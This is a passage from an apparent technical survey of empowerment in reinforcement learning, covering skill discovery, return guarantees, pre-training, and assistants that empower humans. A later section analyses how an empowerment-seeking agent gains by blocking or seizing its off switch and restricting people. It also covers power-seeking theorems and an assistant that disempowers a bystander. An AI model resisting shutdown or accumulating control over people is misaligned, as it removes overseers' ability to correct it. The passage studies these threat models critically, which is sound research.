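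The amounts of training are harder to compare. Ji, Lin and colleagues report their score after one billion steps and say the earlier method had the same amount of training. But their settings specify two billion steps per run, plus 0.9 simulated steps for each of those. If they took the score halfway through such a run, the "anti-exploration" term had reached only 40 per cent of its final weight.

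The extra steps come from copying the state in which the agent switches policies and running new skills from the copy. This ensures that the skill is independent of the starting state, so the discriminator can't get information about the skill from the starting state alone. Exact copying is possible in a simulator but not with a physical robot, which can't put the world back as it was.

Giving the discriminator only the inventory also favours a high score. Twelve of the 22 achievements consist of obtaining a material or making a tool, and the discriminator's input was twelve inventory numbers. Four more achievements, placing a table, furnace, plant or stone, also change this input because they use up things the agent is carrying. Ji, Lin and colleagues had a sensible reason for using only the inventory, because if health and hunger had counted, a skill could have become recognizable by injuring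 the agent. But they took the figure of 5.5 from the earlier paper and did not give that method the same focus on the inventory. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from empowerment and how much from directing the agent towards the variables that most achievements involve.

Changing the skill reward raises another doubt about what the score measures:

| Weight of the "anti-exploration" term | Achievements | Does the reward give a lower bound on empowerment? |
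| --- | --- | --- |
| None throughout | More than 9 | No |
| Increases during training | 7 to 8 | Yes, by the end |
| Full throughout | Far fewer | Yes |

The agent whose estimates had no valid connection to empowerment at the end of training had the most achievements, and the agent that used the bound from the beginning did worst. The exploratory reward was clearly important, so the high score isn't by itself evidence that maximizing empowerment produces complex behaviour. But the increasing weight produced the highest empowerment estimate of the three, so early exploration helped the agent find skills that the bound alone did not.

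### Tools, shelter and survival

The agent's behaviour in the game resembles several predictions researchers had made about empowered agents. It gathers wood and saplings, builds a crafting table and uses it to make tools. In one recorded episode, the potential policy collected wood, placed a table and made a wooden sword in its 100 steps. Different skills then started from the same state and, between them, made a pickaxe, planted a sapling, collected stone, built a furnace, slept and defeated an enemy.

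Ji, Lin and colleagues describe this as gathering power and then spending it. The estimated empowerment rises while the agent follows the potential policy, and falls as a skill commits it to one outcome. Similarly, the hiker can still choose any of eight places for the night when she is at the summit, but not after she has walked down to a village. Their illustration uses one training run and four skills per environment, so it shows that this pattern can occur, but not how often.

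Early in training, the agent also surrounds itself with plants and crafting tables when enemies appear at night. Ji, Lin and colleagues call the result a house and treat it as a way for the agent to protect its future control. Their main example comes from a single run, but they also show selected images of structures from the other four runs, so more than one agent built them. We can't tell from these images how often this happened or whether the structures kept enemies out.

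At least part of the building has a simpler explanation than protection. Placing a table or a sapling changes the inventory, which helps the discriminator recognize the skill even when no enemy is near. If the agent built just as much in a test without enemies, protection would not be the reason.

The evidence for survival behaviour is also a single-run example, in which the agent avoids or kills zombies and skeletons. The theory predicts this behaviour, because a dead agent can't influence anything. Ji, Lin and colleagues compare this agent with one that earned a point for every step it stayed alive, which learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting. Empowerment over the inventory therefore gives an agent a reason to learn crafting as well as to survive.

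### High information without useful behaviour

The robot tasks also showed that a higher estimate of empowerment doesn't always mean more practical control. In a continuous world without noise, tiny differences in an agent's state can make the mutual information between its skills and its states unlimited. Ji, Lin and colleagues reduced this problem by adding random noise to the states used to train the discriminator. Jung and colleagues had also reduced it by adding noise, and both groups had to choose how much to add.

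Noise solved only part of the problem. The standard version of SEE scores a skill by the difference between the codes of two states, z·(φ(s₊) − φ(s₀)). Ji, Lin and colleagues tried replacing this difference with a network that could combine the two states in any way. With the ant, the estimated empowerment went up, but the ant explored less and its potential policy no longer reached the middle. In the ball task, the ball visited 280 of the arena's 576 squares during training, compared with 539 for the standard version. The more flexible network could tell skills apart by details that had little effect on where the ant or ball went.

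A second test concerned which states to use when training the discriminator. Empowerment is defined for a given starting state, which suggests using the exact states in which skills begin. With the ant, this made the discriminator fit small details of those states, and the agent got high information while hardly moving. For the robot tasks, Ji, Lin and colleagues therefore trained the discriminator on pairs of states from anywhere along a skill's path. In the game, training on such pairs made the empowerment estimate collapse even though the agent still had many achievements, so they kept the exact starting states there.

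The estimates in the robot tasks also have a bias that the inequalities don't cover. To reuse its recorded experience, the agent relabels old steps with whichever skill would have earned the most reward. Ji, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces bias and makes some skills collapse into one another. They did not use relabelling in the game, but even there the potential policy is trained on a network's prediction of the bound, and that prediction can be too high. A rising curve of estimated empowerment is therefore best read alongside a measure of behaviour, such as the ant's distance from the middle or the gripper's distance from the cubes, and Ji, Lin and colleagues present both.

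## Whether more distinguishable skills help with later tasks

Salge and colleagues proposed the AI Empowerment Hypothesis, which states that an agent that maximizes its empowerment will behave in ways that help with many different goals. They illustrate it with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open, because it prepares them for something they may need to do later. Salge and colleagues intended empowerment to measure this preparedness.

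Early successes such as the balanced pole are weak support for such a general claim, because they depended partly on the designers' knowledge of the task. Salge and colleagues leave open when empowerment helps with a task specified only later. To test that, an agent would have to prepare without knowing its task, then face a range of tasks not chosen to suit empowerment. Researchers would also need to compare its results with those of an agent that had prepared differently or not at all. The agent could use its preparation either by picking the best of its finished skills or by learning the new task from a better starting point.

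### A guarantee for the best skill

Ji and colleagues prove a result about picking among finished skills in worlds with finitely many states. An agent has learned a set of skills from a state s₀. Someone then draws a random reward for every state and tells the agent what the rewards are. The agent works out how much each skill would earn on average over its occupancy, and picks the best. If J is the return of this best skill, averaged over all possible draws, then

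J ≥ I / (c√(2π)),

where I is the mutual information between skill and future state in nats, and c is the largest value of ln(1 + x)/√x, about 0.80. The denominator is about 2.02, so each nat of information guarantees about half a unit of return. The result holds for any set of skills. With the best possible skills, I is the potential empowerment of s₀, so moving to a state of higher empowerment raises the guarantee.

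The rewards are independent and follow bell curves with a mean of zero, so any fixed behaviour earns nothing on average and J measures only the benefit of having a choice. In the simplest case, the variance of each reward equals the number of states |S|, which keeps the result from depending on how finely a researcher divides the world into states. Splitting each state in two makes the rewards of the halves partly cancel, but it also doubles the variance, which exactly offsets the cancellation.

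The proof has three steps.

1. The best skill earns at least as much as any particular skill z, and at least as much as a random pick from the skills. Let X and Y be the returns of these two alternatives. The larger of them is (X + Y)/2 + |X − Y|/2. Both average zero over the rewards, so J is at least half the average of |X − Y|.
2. The difference X − Y also follows a bell curve. Its variance is |S| Σₛ (p_z(s) − p̄(s))², where p_z is the occupancy of skill z and p̄ is the average occupancy. A bell curve with standard deviation σ has an average absolute value of σ√(2/π), so J is at least σ/√(2π). This is true for every skill, and so it is true for D, the root mean square of these standard deviations over all skills.
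3. Skills can carry a lot of information only if their occupancies differ a lot from the average. For each later state, the divergence between the observer's beliefs about the skill before and after seeing that state is at most ln(1 + χ²), where χ² measures the same change by squared differences. Since ln(1 + χ²) is at most c√χ², averaging over the states gives I ≤ cD. Combining this with J ≥ D/√(2π) gives the theorem.

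Suppose an agent has four skills that each lead to a different room, and only the room reached matters. The information is ln 4 = 1.39 nats, which guarantees a return of at least 0.69. The actual return averages 2.06, because the agent can choose the best of four room rewards, each with a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all of the gap comes from step 1, which compares only one skill with a random pick, although the agent can choose the best of all four. Step 3 loses almost nothing here, because D is √3 and cD is also 1.39.

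The table adds less reliable skills, which reach each wrong room equally often, and larger numbers of rooms:

| Rooms and skills | Chance of reaching own room | Information in nats | Guaranteed return | Actual return | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 15 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 1.24 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 2.06 | 3.0 |
| 16 | 1 | 2.77 | 1.37 | 7.06 | 5.1 |
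| 100 | 1 | 4.61 | 2.28 | 25.1 | 11 |

Ji and colleagues also found, in their own small examples, that the bound gets tighter as the agent's control becomes more reliable and looser as the number of rooms grows. Half-trained skills can be more useful than you would expect from the information they carry. In the first row, they carry only 4 per cent of the information of perfect skills but earn 20 per cent of the return. This is because return grows in proportion to how much probability a skill shifts towards its own room, whereas information at first grows with the square of that shift.

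### More information but a lower return

A lower bound does not rank states, so the state with more empowerment can be the worse place to wait for a task. Ji and colleagues compare two starting states, which we can picture as junctions. At junction A, two skills lead reliably to two different rooms, so empowerment is 1 bit. Junction B has three skills and three rooms. Each skill reaches its own room with probability 23/30 and each of the other two with probability 7/60, so empowerment is only 0.57 bits. An agent that maximizes empowerment therefore prefers A, but the best skill earns an average reward of 0.95 at B and 0.80 at A.

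This comparison depends on how Ji and colleagues scale the rewards. They treat the junctions as separate worlds, so the rewards have a variance of 3 at B and 2 at A. If both junctions are in the same world and every room's reward has a standard deviation of 1, the returns are 0.55 at B and 0.56 at A, so A is slightly better. A small change to the example restores their conclusion. If each skill at B succeeds with probability 0.8 and reaches each wrong room with probability 0.1, the return at B is 0.59, although the skills still carry only 0.66 bits.

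B can be better because a third room gives the agent another chance of a high reward. Occasional wrong turns reduce the agent's average reward by only a fraction of the difference between two rooms' rewards, but they have a larger effect on how well an observer can identify the skill.

### Differences too small to matter

In a continuous world, one set of skills can carry more information than another and still make much less difference to the return. A robot might have 1,024 skills, each of which stops at a different point inside a circle on the floor with a radius of one centimetre. If each skill takes one step and γ = 0.9, the skills carry 9 bits. If the reward changes by at most 1 unit per metre, the returns of any two skills differ by at most 0.018, so it hardly matters which one the robot picks. Two skills that lead to points ten metres apart carry only 0.9 bits, but their returns can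 differ by as much as 9.

Ji and colleagues prove that this can happen with any number of skills and a circle of any size. With infinitely many skills, the information has no limit, but the differences in return stay just as small.

The guarantee for finite worlds does not apply here because it assumes that neighbouring states have unrelated rewards. If each of the 1,024 points had an independent reward, reaching exactly the right one would be valuable. Some tasks are a little like that, such as turning the dial of a combination lock, but a cup one millimetre further to the left is usually just as useful. Information would be a good guide to return only if the noise that researchers add to continuous states blurred differences too small to affect the reward, and the size of those differences depends on the task.

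### Rewards that favour some states

The guarantee also assumes that the distribution of rewards favors no state over another. Ji and colleagues show that without this assumption, the bound shrinks to √λ times its original value, where λ is the smallest variance of the rewards in any direction, scaled so that λ = 1 when the assumption holds. A direction is a pattern of rewards over the states, such as "high in the left half and low in the right". If the rewards never vary along some pattern, λ is zero and the guarantee disappears.

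The actual return can also be zero. Suppose an agent can go to any of 100 rooms in a building, and its task depends only on the temperature, which is the same in every room. The agent has 100 perfectly distinguishable skills, but they all earn the same reward, so J is zero. Ji and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any number of skills, even when the total variance of the rewards stays fixed.

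The two junctions are a less extreme case. If only the three rooms at B ever contain rewards, an agent waiting at A gains nothing from its choice of skill. Empowerment is still higher at A, because it depends only on what the agent can control. A designer can correct for this by choosing which variables count, as with the inventory in the survival game, but that requires knowing something about the later tasks.

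Ji and colleagues therefore call their theorem a partial answer to the hypothesis. The theorem supports empowerment as preparation for later tasks when the agent controls a small number of separate outcomes, any of which might matter later. It doesn't support the hypothesis for current methods in general, and it doesn't cover how the agent learns what its new rewards are.

### Learning from the average of the skills

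Eysenbach and colleagues, in their earlier work on the geometry of skills, studied an agent that keeps learning after it receives its task. The agent starts with some distribution ρ over states, which describes where it spends its time. An adversary picks the worst possible reward, and the agent then moves to a new distribution ρ*. Its total cost is

regret + D(ρ*‖ρ),

where regret is how much less ρ* earns than the best policy would, and the divergence, in nats, is the cost of changing behaviour. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the best starting distribution is the average occupancy of the skills that maximize mutual information. The cost in the worst case is then equal to that maximum.

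In the example with four rooms, the average of the skills spends a quarter of the time in each room. If the task strongly rewards a single room, the agent should spend all its time there, with a penalty of ln 4 = 1.39 nats. An agent that started with 70 per cent of its time in one room and 10 per cent in each of the others would do worse, because the adversary could reward one of the less-visited rooms, and the penalty for moving there would be ln 10 = 2.30 nats.

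The argument runs as follows.

1. For a given reward r, the agent's cheapest response is to multiply each ρ(s) by e^r(s) and rescale. This ignores the limits on which distributions the agent can reach, but convex duality gives the same final result when the response has to respect them.
2. Suppose the adversary wants to draw the agent towards a reachable distribution ρ⁺. The worst reward for this purpose is ln[ρ⁺(s)/ρ(s)] plus a constant, and the agent's total cost is then D(ρ⁺‖ρ).
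3. The best start is therefore the one whose furthest reachable distribution is as near as possible. This is the same problem as finding the centre in the radius theorem, and the average of the optimal skills solves it.

This result covers every possible reward, but it depends on an idealized way of learning. The agent directly changes how much time it spends in each state, as if it already knew which policy would produce each distribution. A real agent has to adjust a network's parameters and explore to find out what each adjustment does. Eysenbach and colleagues describe their learning algorithm as very strong and hypothetical, and suggest designing skills for more realistic ones.

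They are less optimistic about using the skills without further learning. Every skill that maximizes mutual information is the best policy for some reward, but for many rewards none of these skills is the best policy. Maximizing mutual information requires no more skills than there are states, while the number of policies that might be best for some task can be far larger. An agent that only picks among its learned skills will therefore often do worse than it could. J doesn't measure this shortfall, because it compares the best skill with a fixed behaviour that earns zero rather than with the best policy for the task.

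Eysenbach and colleagues checked two obvious remedies. One was to count actions as well as states in the mutual information, and the other to train a separate policy for every combination of state and action. In their counterexamples, both still missed policies that were best for some reward. They knew of no practical method that finds all such policies.

### A test of empowerment as pre-training

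Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, tested in a small grid world whether pre-training on empowerment gives a policy a better starting point. They trained one policy without skill labels, using the empowerment of each state as its reward. They then rewarded it for reaching a goal cell instead, and measured whether it learned faster than a policy trained from scratch.

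They first had to choose a horizon. In their grid, 32-step empowerment is almost the same everywhere, so it gives the agent little to learn from. They added up the empowerment for all horizons up to the length of an episode, weighting horizon k + 1 by λᵏ. With λ = 0.95, one-step empowerment has full weight and 32-step empowerment about a fifth of that. This sum worked well without further adjustment. When they used a single horizon instead, intermediate lengths helped more than very short or very long ones.

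The benefit also depended on the learning algorithm:

| Algorithm | What the agent received | Effect of pre-training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| REINFORCE | Its position | Clearly faster learning |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | Its position | Faster learning |
| Actor-critic | Its position | Faster learning, but a smaller gap |
| PPO | An image showing the agent and the goal | No clear benefit or harm |
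| DQN | An image showing the agent and the goal | Some improvement |

REINFORCE is a simple algorithm whose updates vary a lot by chance, and the later algorithms in the table include ways to reduce this variation. For the first three, Schneider and colleagues trained the policy separately on every possible goal, in 835 runs per algorithm. For PPO and DQN, they drew a new goal at random in each episode. They report that DQN learned faster and reached better final performance, but describe the differences for both PPO and DQN as comparatively minor.

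Schneider and colleagues suspect that pre-training stabilizes learning, so algorithms that are already stable gain less from it. The experiment can't confirm this, because the agents with the more advanced algorithms also received images and faced changing goals. A simpler explanation for at least some of the benefit is that a policy trained on empowerment tends to go to central cells, which are closer to the goals on average. In an open 10 × 10 grid, for example, a random cell is on average 5 steps from one of the four central cells and 9 steps from a corner.

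They also compared two policies based on empowerment. One moved towards states with high empowerment. The other chose its actions in each state with the probabilities that achieve the channel capacity there, without seeking states with higher empowerment. With REINFORCE, both learned faster than a policy trained from scratch, and the one that moved towards high empowerment learned fastest. This is some evidence that the agent's position matters as well as the variety of its behaviour. The theorem by Eysenbach and colleagues concerns the average of whole skills rather than a choice of single actions, so this comparison doesn't test it directly.

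Any valid cell could be the goal in this experiment, which matches the assumption that no state is more likely than another to be rewarded. We would expect empowerment to do well under these conditions, and the results don't show how it would do if most goals were in a few remote corners. REINFORCE also benefited in a version of the grid where the agent sometimes slipped sideways, but that test had the same kind of goals.

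The practical value of the method is harder to judge. Schneider and colleagues calculated the empowerment of every state before training, which requires the transition probabilities of the whole grid. An agent with that information could plan a route to any goal without learning by trial and error. They also compared pre-training only with starting from scratch, so the experiment doesn't show whether empowerment prepares an agent better than other kinds of pre-training, such as practice at reaching random cells.

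## Control in a world shared with other people

The agents in the last section were alone in their worlds, so keeping their options open harmed nobody. In a shared world, people can use the same resources as an agent, undo its work or switch it off. An agent that seeks states with many available skills therefore has a reason to guard its options against other people.

### What an agent gains by guarding its options

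Suppose an agent has eight skills that lead to eight different results, so its empowerment is 3 bits. Now suppose its owner switches it off half the time before it can act. Whenever that happens, it ends up in the same state whichever skill it picked, so its empowerment falls to ½ × 3 = 1.5 bits. If it can block the switch, its empowerment returns to 3 bits. If it can take control of the switch, being off becomes a ninth result that it can choose, and its empowerment rises to log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits.

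Other people's ordinary activity can reduce an agent's empowerment, as noise does. An agent that can leave a door open or shut has 1 bit of influence over it. If someone else then changes the door's position a quarter of the time, the agent's influence falls to 0.19 bits, and locking that person out restores the full bit.

People can also add to an agent's options. If a person reliably carries out any of four requests, the agent has 2 bits of influence that it would lose by driving the person away. Empowerment then favours keeping people nearby, responsive and predictable, which is different from leaving them free. The agent would restrict people, use them or ignore them, depending on which gives it the greatest number of distinguishable results.

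The steps of the argument have different kinds of support:

| Step | Support |
| --- | --- |
| The agent avoids states where its actions make no difference | Follows from the definition, if the agent can foresee and avoid such states |
| It gathers resources | Follows where resources allow more results; Ji, Lin and colleagues observed it in a survival game |
| It resists being switched off | Follows in small models; the agents in the survival game avoided enemies, not an owner with a switch |
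| It restricts people who get in its way | Follows in small models; a conjecture for realistic settings |

### Power as the ability to reach many goals

The empowered agent seeks options because its reward favours them. Agents with other goals might also seek options, as a means to those goals. Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell had suggested that highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power whatever they were trying to achieve. Others thought that this worry came from picturing machines as people. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the dispute into a mathematical question. Their measure of power is

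POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where the average E runs over randomly drawn reward functions R. V*(s) is the highest discounted total reward that the agent can get from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent can no longer affect it, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step. POWER resembles J, the return of the best skill in the last section, except that the agent can use any policy and not only its learned skills.

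Three small examples show how POWER differs from empowerment. Each state has a reward drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.9:

| What the agent can do | Empowerment for any number of steps | POWER |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay where it is | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| Stay, or visit a second place that it must leave at once | 1 bit | 0.59 |
| Stay, or move to a second place where it can also stay | 1 bit | 0.67 |

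In the last two rows, the agent can always choose which of two places it ends up in, so its empowerment is the same in both. But if the second place has the higher reward, the agent in the middle row can only be there every other step. Turner and colleagues also object that empowerment over a fixed number of steps ignores choices along the way. They suggest that using a channel from actions to whole paths might fix this.

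POWER also depends on reliability. Both machines in an earlier section had two buttons and a capacity of 1 bit, but only the first could produce red on demand. If each colour has its own random reward, POWER is 0.67 for the first machine and 0.62 for the second.

POWER assumes policies that an agent may not know. In a sense, anyone "can" pick the winning lottery ticket, even without knowing which one it is. Turner and colleagues define a second version based on the policies that the agent actually knows. Under this definition, an agent that acts at random in a world with five final places has a POWER of 0.5. Its POWER rises to 0.75 once it can find three of the places and to 0.83 once it can find all five. As with the hiker's trails, learning increases what the agent can do in practice while the world stays the same.

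### The symmetry behind the theorem

The theorem concerns which actions are optimal for most reward functions. Suppose an agent is at a fork. Turning left switches it off for good, while turning right leads to a choice of three rooms where it can stay. The agent's only goal is to maximize its average reward in the long run. If the off state and the three rooms have four different rewards, those rewards can be arranged in 24 ways. The off state has the highest reward in 6 of these, so turning right is optimal in the other 18.

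The general proof relies on swapping rewards.

1. Take any arrangement that makes turning left optimal, and swap the reward of the off state with that of the first room. Turning right is now optimal.
2. Different arrangements remain different after the swap. There are therefore at least as many arrangements that favour the right as the left.
3. The other two rooms add arrangements that favour the right and have no counterpart on the left.

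This works because the right side contains a copy of the left. In general, some way of swapping states must turn everything worth doing on one side into something the agent could do on the other. When γ is below 1, the timing must also match, since delays change the value of a reward. Turner and colleagues describe such symmetries as hard to satisfy. When only the long-run average reward counts, it is enough for the places or cycles where the agent can end up to match, provided these share no states with its remaining options. Irregular randomness in the environment can break even this looser match.

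The theorem applies well to shutdown because a single inescapable state is easy to match. In *Pac-Man*, a player caught by a ghost ends in one "game over" state, while a surviving player can still reach thousands of different cycles. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

An action that leads to more POWER isn't always optimal for more reward functions than the alternative. Suppose an agent can go to place A or place B. From B it can settle in either of two rooms, and from A it can either stay or go on to B. The agent can end up in three places from A and two from B, so their long-run POWER is 3/4 and 2/3. But going to A is best only if A has the highest reward, which is true for a third of reward functions. For the rest, going straight to B is better because stopping at A only delays the agent. Turner and colleagues use an example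 with these same numbers to show that their theorem is not true by definition.

### From optimal policies to trained systems

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that in most real tasks the agent can observe only part of the state. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. A decision-maker is retargetable if changing its parameters, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one outcome to another. This covers every procedure that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes, and many others. Showing that a system is imperfect therefore doesn't rule out a tendency to seek power.

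A trained system's goals are harder to know. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts power-seeking only to the extent that learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on. Training might instead produce habits that earned reward in familiar situations. If no off switch appeared during training, the agent had no chance to learn that blocking one increases reward, and the theorem doesn't show that the agent would work this out.

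The word "most" is also a weaker claim than it seems, because the theorem counts every arrangement of the rewards equally and designers don't choose arrangements at random. If nine designers in ten picked one of the six arrangements that favour the off state, nine agents in ten would turn left. Turner and colleagues recognize that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking, but the theorem doesn't establish that difficulty.

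The theorem also leaves out other people, since nobody else in the agent's environment has goals or options of their own. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents that follow optimal policies and plan far enough ahead tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They add that nobody yet formally understands whether, when or why this happens.

Some of these objections are weaker for an agent trained to maximize its own empowerment. Such an agent is rewarded directly for having options, so there is no need to count reward functions. It is still uncertain whether the agent learns to pursue that reward outside its training environment, and whether restricting people is the best way for it to gain options.

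### Rewarding an assistant for a person's empowerment

A designer can instead reward an agent based on someone else's options. Turner and colleagues cite experiments with games in which an agent that minimized a player's empowerment behaved like an adversary, while agents that maximized it were helpful. Maximizing a person's empowerment is attractive for assistants because they would not need to work out what the person wants. For example, moving an obstacle out of someone's way may help with many different goals.

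Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, train an assistant to maximize the human's effective empowerment,

E[Σₜ γᵗ I(Aₜ; S₊ | sₜ)],

where Aₜ is the human's action at time t and S₊ is a later state. The sum gives the assistant a reason to act now so that the human has more influence later. An earlier method by Yuqing Du and colleagues measured how varied the final states were after random actions. That favours any reachable place, whereas effective empowerment depends on what the human actually does. Myers and colleagues estimate it with contrastive features related to those used for learning skills. They report better results than earlier methods in grids with obstacles, and also apply their method to the cooperative cooking game *Overcooked*.

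A drawback of effective empowerment for this purpose is that it gives a state zero bits if the person always does the same thing there, even if they are getting exactly what they want, because the action then carries no information. For the objective to be above zero, actions must vary, whether because people differ, their goals change or their behaviour is partly random. Myers and colleagues prove that the objective gives a lower bound on the square of the human's average reward when the horizon is long enough. The proof assumes that the human's possible rewards cover all states evenly, that every state is reachable, and that the human is more likely to pick better actions. Like the guarantee in the last section, it doesn't cover people who care about only a few kinds of outcome.

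### A coding assistant that knows when to stop

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that suggest code. An assistant that writes too much may make a decision the programmer wanted to make. The researchers wanted the assistant to write the predictable parts and stop when the programmer had a real choice.

The method starts from the information that the programmer's next token, a word or piece of a word, carries about the later text. This cannot exceed the entropy of the token, so predictable text has low empowerment. A language model estimates how predictable the text is:

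1. Take an existing program and cut it at a random point.
2. Have the model calculate the probability of the text that follows, one token at a time, and multiply these probabilities.
3. Stop just before the product falls to a threshold, 2^(−η), where η is a number that the designer chooses.
4. Train the assistant to suggest exactly that stretch of text.

With η = 0.32, the threshold is about 0.80. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.5, the product is 0.90 after three tokens and 0.45 after four. The assistant learns to suggest the first three and leave the fourth to the programmer.

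Ellis and colleagues trained three assistants with 8 to 14 billion parameters, using solutions to 4,138 programming problems. They tested them on 554 new problems, with a larger language model playing the programmer. It could accept or reject each suggestion and then add up to ten tokens. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The comparison methods were untrained assistants, with or without a length limit, and assistants trained on stretches of fixed or random length:

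| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Trained to empower | Best comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6 | 7.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0 | 10.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2 | 17.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8 | 19.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9 | 17.4 |

The standard errors are between 1 and 2 percentage points, so five of the six improvements are clear. The abstract's average gain of 192 per cent over a trained baseline is harder to support, because the gains in these six tests over the baseline trained on 20-token stretches range from 31 to 191 per cent and average 107. The simulated programmer had also written the training solutions, so the assistant was learning to predict the same model that was later used to evaluate it.

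A study with 18 human participants avoids that problem. Each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for up to 25 minutes and then for up to 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant used the new method with η = 4, and the other was the untrained model with suggestions limited to 20 tokens.

| | Trained to empower | Untrained, limited length |
| --- | --- | --- |
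| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

These differences suggest that participants liked an assistant that interrupted them less and guessed more cautiously. The study doesn't show that empowerment was the reason, because the other assistant wasn't trained in when to stop. Unpredictability is also an imperfect sign of an important choice, since a variable's name may be hard to guess but matter little, and there may be a serious mistake in a predictable line.

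Ellis and colleagues note that training an assistant to empower itself would risk creating a general power-seeking agent. They also report that Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025), measured the empowerment of agents without training them to increase it, and found a strong correlation between effective empowerment and performance on web tasks. Such estimates could help compare agents on tasks that have no defined score. The correlation doesn't show that training an agent for empowerment would improve its performance, since an agent that is good at web tasks would probably have more influence over web pages anyway.

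### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant can harm someone other than its user without seeking power for itself. Suppose a box blocks the user's way out of a four-cell room, and without the box the user could reach 16 cells. The assistant can move the box only to the doorway of a bystander in an identical room. Moving it raises the user's empowerment from 2 to 4 bits and lowers the bystander's from 4 to 2. An assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment would count this as a gain of 2 bits.

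*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* tests whether an assistant that maximizes one person's empowerment reduces another's. Its grid worlds, called Disempower-Grid, each contain a user, a bystander, an assistant and boxes that can block the way. During the assistant's training, the user and the bystander plan paths to their own goals, and a new goal appears whenever one of them succeeds. The assistant's objective doesn't include the bystander's empowerment, which the researchers measure after training. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) reports that, in these tests, maximizing the user's empowerment measurably reduced the bystander's in 27 to 56 per cent of the randomly generated grids. These percentages measure how often harm occurred in the grids, not how severe it was or how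 often it would occur elsewhere.

Adding the two people's empowerment together would not prevent the exchange with the box, since the total is 6 bits before and after. A designer also has to decide how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain.

### Influence without attainment

Even when an assistant helps only one person, giving that person more influence over outcomes can leave them less able to get what they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct an example in which a person has three steps and one of four possible goals. One assistant lets the person flip any of seven switches unrelated to the goals, but blocks the goals. The other freezes the switches and lets the person reach any goal.

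| | Switches | Goals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empowerment | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Information that the path reveals about the goal | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Chance of reaching the chosen goal | 0 | 1 |

With the switches, the person can flip any one of the seven or do nothing at each step, which gives 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. With the goals, the person can reach any of four goals at any of three steps or reach none, which gives 13 possible paths, or about 3.7 bits. Empowerment here is measured over whole paths, and the person can react along the way, so the defects of the fixed-horizon measure don't explain the result. An assistant that maximized empowerment would choose the useless switches, and adding switches or steps could make its preference for them arbitrarily strong.

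The middle row of the table is what Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call goal revelation, the mutual information between a person's goal and the path that follows. Maximizing it would reject the switches, but it doesn't measure whether the person reaches the goal. For example, if a person has two possible goals and reaches the chosen one 90 per cent of the time, an observer learns 0.9 bits about the goal from the path, provided every failure looks the same. If the controls are swapped, so that pursuing either goal produces the result meant for the other, an observer who knows about the swap still learns 0.9 bits, even though the person never succeeds.

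An agent's own skills have the same symmetry, but there it is harmless. If an agent swaps the labels of "go left" and "go right", it still has the same set of skills. The labels do matter for a person's goals, because someone who wanted to go left has not succeeded by going right.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that if a person can reliably reach each of several separate goals, the path must reveal a lot about the goal, and the person's empowerment must be at least as high as that information. Neither converse holds. In 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, the state with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation 57.8 per cent of the time, compared with the 2 per cent expected by chance. The conditions favoured agreement between the two measures, because every outcome was a possible goal and nobody had swapped the controls.

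To measure attainment, the assistant needs a list of possible goals and a model of how the person would pursue each one. Empowerment was meant to work without this information. Changing the list can also change which state looks best. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of the three quantities is a safe objective by itself.
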